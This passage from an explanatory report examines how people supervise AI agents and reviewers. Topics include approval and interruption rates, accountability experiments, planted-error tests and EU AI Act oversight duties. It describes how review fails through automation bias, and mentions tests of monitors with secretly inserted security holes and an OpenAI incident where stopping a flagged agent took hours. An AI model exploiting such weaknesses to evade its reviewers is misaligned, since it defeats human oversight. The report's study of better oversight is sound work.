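The figures probably exaggerate the harm of a late hand-over. Alibaba randomly chose which workers supervised the agent, but not when a hand-over happened. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics of the customer, the worker and the chat, but could not match them on how angry the customer would become. The chats with upset customers had by definition all gone badly, while many of the human-handled chats they were matched with had gone well. Some of the upset customers would have been just as angry if a person had handled the chat.

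Unprompted takeovers came earlier and went better than prompted ones. This fits the idea that timing matters, but workers may have chosen to take over the chats they thought they could save.

Late hand-overs also explain only a small part of the overall fall in ratings. Weighting each change in the table by its share of chats gives an average fall of 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 from the randomised comparison. Less than a fifth of that fall comes from hand-overs for upset customers, and about two thirds comes from chats that the agent finished alone, without setting off an alarm. Customers in those chats didn't come back with the same problem more often, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well as a person would, but in a way they liked less.

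Ratings across all chats did not change significantly, so a company that watched only its average rating would have missed these effects. The simple chats made up 6% of the total. In the other 94%, workers who supervised the agent switched to other chats less often than workers without it, and received ratings about 0.09 points higher.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People may also change how they supervise an AI as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

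Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, noting that these users "don't intervene much more often" despite giving the AI more freedom.

Interruptions are not the only form of intervention, however, because a user who approves each step can also refuse one. Suppose a new user refuses 3% of requests and interrupts 5% of turns. If each turn contains ten requests, the user steps in during about 30% of turns. If it contains only one, the figure is about 8%. If the same user later turned approvals off and interrupted 9% of turns, they would step in far less often than before with ten requests per turn, and about as often with one. The 8% figure may be more realistic for most work, since the typical turn lasts only about 45 seconds, but the most can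 go wrong in long turns.

Many interruptions are not responses to errors. About a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt.

It is also unclear whether individual users changed. The data cover people who signed up after September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the agent heavily. These heavy users may have been more willing to give it freedom from the start.

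The data don't show how many errors people caught, so we can't tell whether oversight became weaker. In the experiment with paid testers, people approving commands one by one caught only about one dangerous command in seven. If users were catching about as few, they lost little by dropping the approvals. They would have lost more if they had also stopped watching, but the interruptions suggest that many kept watching.

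Figures from Anthropic's staff fit this more hopeful view. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But the agent was improving over the same period, so fewer interventions may have been necessary. A task can also look successful because nobody has noticed the error yet.

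People seem to be least involved in the most complex work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Oversight of difficult work therefore depends increasingly on the agent handing over to a person, which fails when the agent doesn't detect its own mistake.

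Approving every step is becoming less common. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off approvals or exempted a type of command from them by June 2026. In August, the company made an automated check the default on most plans, though users of those plans can still choose manual approval.

### Moving the work of supervision

Supervisors who approve less may be putting their effort into other parts of supervision. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to diagram how they supervised the agents. From the sessions and diagrams, the researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand and updating reusable instructions.

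They then looked for the same stages in Reddit discussions among developers, who described putting more effort into planning, giving some of the supervision to other agents, and writing down corrections they kept having to repeat. Writing corrections down partly solves the problem, mentioned earlier, that an AI may not remember what a manager told it last time. The emphasis on planning fits the finding that Claude Code's users reject far more plans than commands.

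This kind of study can show where people put their effort but not whether that effort works. Park and colleagues did not count the errors that the developers caught or missed. They also showed participants an older model of supervision before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) counted who caught the errors in a physics experiment. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that ran an X-ray instrument for more than 50 hours over three sessions. A lead agent passed instructions to specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and charted the results. Afterwards, the researchers used AI to trace each corrected error through the complete record of messages.

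The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but caught someone else's mistake in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three sessions. The lead agent did so in 18%, 25% and 22%. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant, since different participants often made, noticed and fixed the error. The scientist made only one fix in all three sessions.

The scientist and the agents tended to notice different problems. Agents found problems by reading code and logs, and they also corrected the scientist's mistakes, such as a wrong data folder and a number that was off by a factor of ten. The scientist often found problems by looking at the results. In one case, the scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a map of the measurements that the points were still 0.05 mm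 apart, and a specialist agent corrected the code.

Approving each step would not have caught that error, because the setting was right but had the wrong effect. A finance manager could approve an instruction to use the current staff list and still receive a budget with last year's headcount. Reviewers can therefore use their time better by checking the result than by approving each step, as long as a bad step can still be undone.

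These counts cover only the errors that somebody caught, so they don't show what share of all errors the team caught. The classification is also imperfect, since a human annotator who checked samples of the traced corrections and decisions fully agreed with between 62% and 86% of them. A single scientist at a single instrument may also not be typical.

### Do reviewers lose the skill to find errors?

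The scientist spotted the misplaced measurements partly by knowing what a good map should look like. People usually learn what good work looks like by doing it, so a reviewer who no longer does the work may gradually get worse at judging it.

Some people who use AI heavily fear that they are already losing skills. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, which summarises the results, describes how supervising AI takes technical skills that people may lose by relying on it. One engineer said that when producing work is so easy, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something."

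These are the impressions of people at one company, and they don't show that anyone has become worse at finding errors. People may also gain other skills from working with AI. The same summary mentions engineers taking on tasks outside their main expertise, though this could leave them reviewing work they understand less well.

The summary also reports that engineers now ask the AI routine questions before asking colleagues, and that mentoring has declined. A junior employee who rarely asks senior colleagues for help has fewer chances to learn what they look for in a review, and may be slower to escalate to them when something seems wrong.

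Reviewers can also become less familiar with a particular piece of work without becoming less skilled. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, and the team that maintains it says nobody fully understands how it fits together. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which leaves little time for a person to follow each one. An excellent programmer could miss an error in such a system because the error depends on a part that nobody on the team has read.

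The Taobao researchers, Wang and colleagues, warn of a similar loss if some workers only supervise the AI. Those workers might step in sooner, but they could lose their knowledge of customers' problems and wear themselves out on angry chats. Their 17-day experiment was too short to test this.

Other changes in review can look like a loss of skill. The testers who approved more dangerous commands late in a session had not forgotten within a few hours how to recognise one. Experienced users who stop approving each step may still be able to judge a step as well as before. To detect a loss of skill, an employer would have to give reviewers work with planted errors and plenty of time to check it, then repeat the test after they had used AI for months. Comparing them with a group that had kept doing the work by hand would show whether the AI was responsible.

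Even reviewers who keep all their skill may become less useful as AI improves. In Merali's experiment, people seemed able to improve work that was about as good as their own, but added nothing to work that was much better. A finance manager could reach the same point once the AI writes better budgets than the manager can. The manager might still notice a wrong headcount, but would have more trouble telling a bad forecast from a good one that relies on an unfamiliar method.

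## What makes reviewers check better and escalate for good reasons?

Few remedies for careless review have passed a proper test. In one of the best recent tests, students accepted far fewer bad AI suggestions when they had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. Holding people accountable for their accuracy has also worked in some experiments, though not in all. Much of the other advice, such as giving each AI agent one accountable human owner, is sensible but untested.

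### Answering for accuracy

In the flight simulations described earlier, people missed problems that an automated aid failed to announce. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried to reduce these errors by making participants answer for how they had done. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who had to answer for something else, such as speed, did not improve. By the same logic, a finance manager who has to explain late budgets but not wrong ones has a reason to approve budgets faster.

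A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

The results for professionals are weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that holding airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights. Pilots already answer for their flights every day, so an experimenter's questions may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same link for students. But conscientious people may both feel accountable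 and check carefully, so the link doesn't show that making someone feel accountable would help.

Reminding people of their responsibility may do nothing. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which stressing that users were responsible for the final decision didn't help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. A reminder is weaker than accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires somebody to ask questions and judge the answers.

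Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in people supervising automation, and in both a researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins told half of 40 participants to expect an interview after a computer game with an automated partner. Those participants shared resources differently from the rest, but did not feel significantly more prepared to justify their decisions. Experiments like these also leave unclear how long the effect of accountability lasts, because they take an hour or so, while a manager may review an AI's budgets for years.

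Accountability can also make people look for the wrong things. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept over the most accurate information. For example, a finance manager who knows that the chief financial officer wants a low budget may quickly find a duplicated licence but overlook an implausibly large saving.

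### Answering for the method or the result

An employer can hold a manager accountable for the outcome, such as the number of errors left in the final budget, or for the process, such as how the manager checked it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under particular conditions. People must learn they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should also care about accuracy, and care more about how people reach their decisions than about what they decide.

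Process accountability is appealing when errors are rare, because a manager who signs every draft without reading it will still usually get a good result. Asking how the manager checked the headcount in a draft can expose the lack of checking before an error causes harm.

But the better method depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) compared the two in three studies where people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability led to better judgements when each piece counted separately, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Comparing headcounts with a staff list is closer to the first kind of task, and judging whether a sales forecast fits a hiring plan is closer to the second. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, also see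 blind spots in the research that favours process accountability.

As Cummings (2006) explains in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, participants in the flight experiment had to justify both their strategies and their results. The experiment therefore cannot settle which kind of justification is better for people who supervise automation.

### Giving a reason first

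Recent experiments with generative AI have mostly changed the reviewing task rather than whom the reviewer answers to. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), university students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, then each received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately flawed. For example, one cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. The researchers randomly assigned some students to justify each decision in writing, while others only had to accept or reject each suggestion. The main comparison covered 129 students.

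| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The last two rows use the signal detection formulas from earlier, counting each rejection as a flag. Students who had to give reasons were much better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, so they had not just become more suspicious.

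The effect is large for such a simple change, but the students' explanations were often superficial, and some students lacked the knowledge to recognise a flaw. They also wrote them only once, in class, for suggestions that were wrong half the time. A manager who had to write a reason for each of a budget's 120 entries would probably soon start pasting in the same one, such as "checked against source". Asking for reasons on only the few entries that matter most would be more realistic.

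The wording of the question may matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that make people reflect on an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People who had to examine the plan's assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether the AI's work contained errors, followed by those who had to do this and also answer "what if" questions. People who got only the "what if" questions were the least accurate, behind those who got no prompt, so adding questions doesn't necessarily help.

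A stricter method is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The AI company TinyFish describes how this worked in the study behind the US approval of Paige Prostate, a tool that looks for cancer in tissue samples. Pathologists had to enter their own classification in an electronic form before they saw the tool's finding. If the tool disagreed, they had to reconsider a position they had already taken, which is harder to ignore than an invitation to object.

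Some evidence supports the general idea. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which people used AI suggestions more critically when the suggestions arrived late or only on request. But a manager who writes a whole budget before opening ALEX-3's draft loses most of the benefit of having the AI. The manager could instead write down the current headcount and a rough total first, then compare them with the draft.

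### Cheaper checks in the right places

Reviewers also correct more errors when correcting them is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI.

Tao and colleagues point out that writing assistants often list a series of changes and then offer to apply them all, so accepting everything takes one click while rejecting one change takes several. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends making it easier to check work than to accept it uncritically, and objects that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait". For example, each headcount in a budget could link to the line of the staff list it came from. That would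 help only if the software made the link, because a link written by the AI could be as wrong as the figure.

Even checks that take little effort add up, and people who face too many stop responding to them. TinyFish cites a study of 112 primary-care clinicians in which each additional alert during a patient's visit was associated with 30% lower odds that the clinician would accept an alert. If clinicians accepted half of all alerts at first, five more alerts would lower that to about 14%. At one hospital, a new records system raised the number of drug alerts sixfold, and acceptance of the most severe ones fell from 100% to 8.4%. Neither result comes from an experiment, so other changes may have contributed.

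TinyFish therefore recommends reviewing the actions that are hardest to reverse. A coding agent can run hundreds of commands on a separate copy of a program without doing lasting harm, while a purchasing agent may spend real money in four steps. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) instead proposes using scarce review time where it improves quality most.

A simple formula combines the two ideas. If *p* is the chance of an error, *r* the chance that a check finds it, and *L* the loss that nobody can recover later, a check is worth

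$$p \times r \times L$$

Suppose a check finds half of all errors. If 5% of payments are wrong and each wrong payment loses 1,000 for good, checking one payment is worth 25. If 20% of draft forecasts are wrong, but each error costs only 50 because the company will find and fix nearly all of them next month, checking one forecast is worth 5. The manager should check the payment first, even though the forecast is four times as likely to be wrong.

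This argument has not been tested as a policy. It also depends on knowing the error rates, and a company that stops reviewing its forecasts may not notice when they become less accurate.

### Planting errors

A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some and counting how many they find. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out that other sectors already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and American clinical laboratories must process test samples without knowing the right results, or face sanctions.

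Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research want AI companies to test their own oversight in the same way. A company would plant flaws among its AI agents' work, such as a change that secretly opens a security hole, and report the share that got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has run tests like this on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, but no company has published one for the human reviewers behind them. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands came close, but it used hired testers.

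Pistillo and colleagues also propose planting flawed proposals among the decisions that only humans may make, such as whether to release a model. The share that people reject would help show whether they are really deciding. But rejecting most of the flawed proposals would not be enough if people responded too late. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the agent.

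*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a related test, the reliance drill, in which an organisation deliberately makes an AI's answers worse to see whether people follow its advice on problems they would solve better alone. To interpret the result, the organisation must know how well those people do without the AI.

People look harder when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect tests of reviewers to overstate how much they normally catch. TinyFish recommends running the tests continuously and tracking each reviewer separately, because a team's average can hide one person who has stopped checking.

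Estimating the share of errors a manager catches takes a lot of planted errors. If a manager catches 40% of errors, a test with 20 planted errors has a 95% margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 100, the margin is still about 10 points. At two planted errors in each weekly budget, reaching 100 would take nearly a year. Before each budget becomes final, somebody also has to remove every planted error the manager missed.

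Measuring recall has a second benefit, which is to separate the quality of the AI from the quality of the review. Azevedo calls it "masking" when corrected results hide how well the AI performs on its own. If the AI gets a share *a* of the entries right and the reviewer corrects a share *r* of the rest, the share of correct entries in the final budget is

$$a + (1-a)\,r$$

If 100 of a budget's 120 entries are right and the reviewer catches 37% of the errors, about 89.5% of the final entries are right. If the AI gets worse and only 96 entries are right, the final figure will be the same if the reviewer improves and catches 47.5% of the errors. A company that looks only at finished budgets would not notice either change, and might give the AI more freedom just as it becomes less reliable.

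The formula can also show when review can't meet a target. If 100 of 120 entries are right at the start, a reviewer would have to catch 70% of the errors to get 95% of the entries right. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, managers in the tool group caught an average of 41%. A company in that position needs a better drafter or a different way of checking, because more sign-offs of the same kind are unlikely to be enough.

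Reviewers don't catch more errors just because someone finds out that their recall is low. Paying them for each planted error they catch should raise recall, according to the model by Yin and colleagues, but this result is so far theoretical.

### What a price does to escalation

If managers escalate too much, a company can penalise needless requests. Under Wiles and colleagues' ticket rule, which did this, the share of managers who escalated fell from nearly all to fewer than half. That drop would be a clear success if the managers who stopped escalating had all reviewed well.

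The published figures make it possible to estimate who stopped. In firms without AI on the organisational chart, 45% of managers in the tool group escalated under the ticket rule, and 58% of decisions matched the quality of the review. Let *x* be the share of managers whose reviews were poor, *a* the share of those managers who escalated, and *b* the share of the others who did:

$$xa + (1-x)b = 0.45 \qquad xa + (1-x)(1-b) = 0.58$$

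Adding the two equations removes *b* and gives *a* = 0.5 + 0.015/*x*. Unless very few reviews were poor, *a* is only slightly more than one half. So about half of the managers who needed a second review didn't ask for one, although asking would have earned them tickets.

Suppose 70 out of 100 managers reviewed poorly, and that free requests came equally from both kinds of manager. The numbers who escalated would then be roughly these:

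| | Poor reviews (70) | Good reviews (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated when free | 68 | 29 |
| Escalated under the ticket rule | 37 | 8 |

The rule would have prevented 21 unnecessary requests and 31 necessary ones. These numbers are approximate, partly because the figure for matching decisions excludes managers who submitted nothing that could be scored.

The ticket rule was also more lenient than most real workplace rules, since it applied only to people who had reviewed well. An employer usually doesn't know how good a review was, so its rule is more likely to treat everyone the same, for example by charging the manager's department or requiring a long form.

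A flat fee for escalating works only if managers have the right amount at stake. Suppose a second review costs the company 20 and catches 40% of errors, and an error left in the budget costs 200. The second review is worth having if the chance of an error is above 25%, because 0.25 × 0.4 × 200 = 20. In the earlier model of blame, the manager keeps half the blame if both reviewers miss an error, so a manager with 100 to lose gains 70 times the chance of an error by escalating. A fee of 17.5 makes this manager escalate exactly when that chance is above 25%.

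The same fee is wrong for managers with more or less to lose. A manager with only 50 to lose will escalate only when the chance of an error is above 50%, so the fee deters needed requests. One with 200 to lose will escalate when the chance is above 12.5%, so the fee still allows needless requests. The fee also works as intended only if managers can judge the chance of an error, which many in the experiment apparently couldn't.

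Another option is to let managers escalate without penalty but hold them fully responsible for any error that gets through. In the model, this removes the benefit of sharing blame, so managers gain from a second review only if it catches errors. But the second reviewer then has nothing to lose by approving the work without reading it.

A company could also require every escalation to name a specific doubt, such as "the headcount looks like last year's". This adds a small task that is easy for someone who has read the budget and hard for someone who hasn't. The second reviewer would also know where to start. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that having to write a reason can improve a decision, but they tested this on accepting suggestions, not on escalating.

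Under this rule, the second reviewer may look only at the headcount and miss the duplicated licence, and a manager with a vague but justified feeling that something is wrong may say nothing. It would be safer to accept "I did not have time to check the staffing section" as a specific doubt, since that is often the most useful thing a second reviewer can know.

### Owners, roles and labels

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each AI agent an explicitly accountable human owner, setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and designing escalation to supplement careful checking. They did not test any of this advice, because their experiment varied only the description of the documents' author.

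Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, seems to recommend the opposite of what they found. Fuller argues that companies miss out on AI's value because they haven't reorganised work around it, and that they should manage an agent much as they would a new member of staff. That means deciding what its job is and what it may not do, making clear who answers for it, and checking its performance regularly. Fuller also suggests that this makes an agent's contribution easier to understand and improves adoption.

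In practice, the two sets of advice overlap a lot. Fuller also wants humans to remain responsible for oversight and risk, and Wiles and colleagues do not object to defining what an agent may do or measuring its performance. A company could follow both without giving its accounts-payable agent a human name. It could write down that the agent may match invoices but not release money, test the agent every month, and specify who is responsible for its mistakes.

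The sources differ over whether it is safe to present the agent as a colleague. Krass reports an interview with a manager whose organisation calls its agent Kevin. When errors occur, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" That question may be a good start to fixing the agent, but it becomes a problem if nobody also asks why the reviewer missed the mistake.

The evidence that the label does harm comes from the small group of managers whose firms already list AI agents on a chart. The evidence that it helps is no better, since calling AI an employee did not make managers more interested in adopting it. Fuller's argument is about how a company organises work over months, which a change of wording in a 20-minute task can't test. Until somebody tests it, the management practices seem worth having without the human name, which looks like an avoidable risk.

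There is also some indirect support for having a single owner. Cummings suggests that involving as few people as possible in a decision may keep them from leaving the work to one another. But an owner also needs time and authority. Someone who is responsible for thirty agents but can't switch any of them off mainly takes the blame when something goes wrong.

### What EU law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but probably not to one that drafts a company's internal budget. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

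The Act requires providers, who develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26, deployers, who use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that automation bias arises on the deployer's side, while Article 14 places its main duty on the provider. A provider can build in a warning, but it can't control how many applications a day an employer gives each reviewer.

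Knowing that an automated aid can fail may not improve people's checking much. In an experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail, and the students underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. In the later experiment with crews, training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

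Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks are important because a second person who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

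None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

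### Checking or only records?

The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified each match. An inspector can tell from the names whom to question, but not whether those people studied the match or only glanced at it.

*Flow-by-Flow* describes how reviewers with more work than they can handle may keep up their usual approval rate by approving some cases in batches and judging others by signs such as the applicant's reputation. The institution would seem to function, and its log would look normal. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly warns that a rule can guarantee reviewers the chance to intervene, but not the ability to tell when they should. It recommends that reviewers demonstrate their ability to override a system and regularly practise the work without it.

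Requiring people to write something down can still make them actually check the work, depending on what they have to write and when. In Tao and colleagues' study, students made better decisions when they had to give a reason for each one. The pathologists had to record a diagnosis without having seen the AI's answer, so they couldn't have copied it. People can enter a name and a time in a log without thinking or looking at the case, and they can add a standard justification after the decision.

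Employers who want evidence of checking could therefore record each reviewer's judgement before showing them the AI's, and record how well each reviewer catches planted errors. Article 14 does not explicitly require either, so a company could formally meet the requirement for "effective" oversight without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch.
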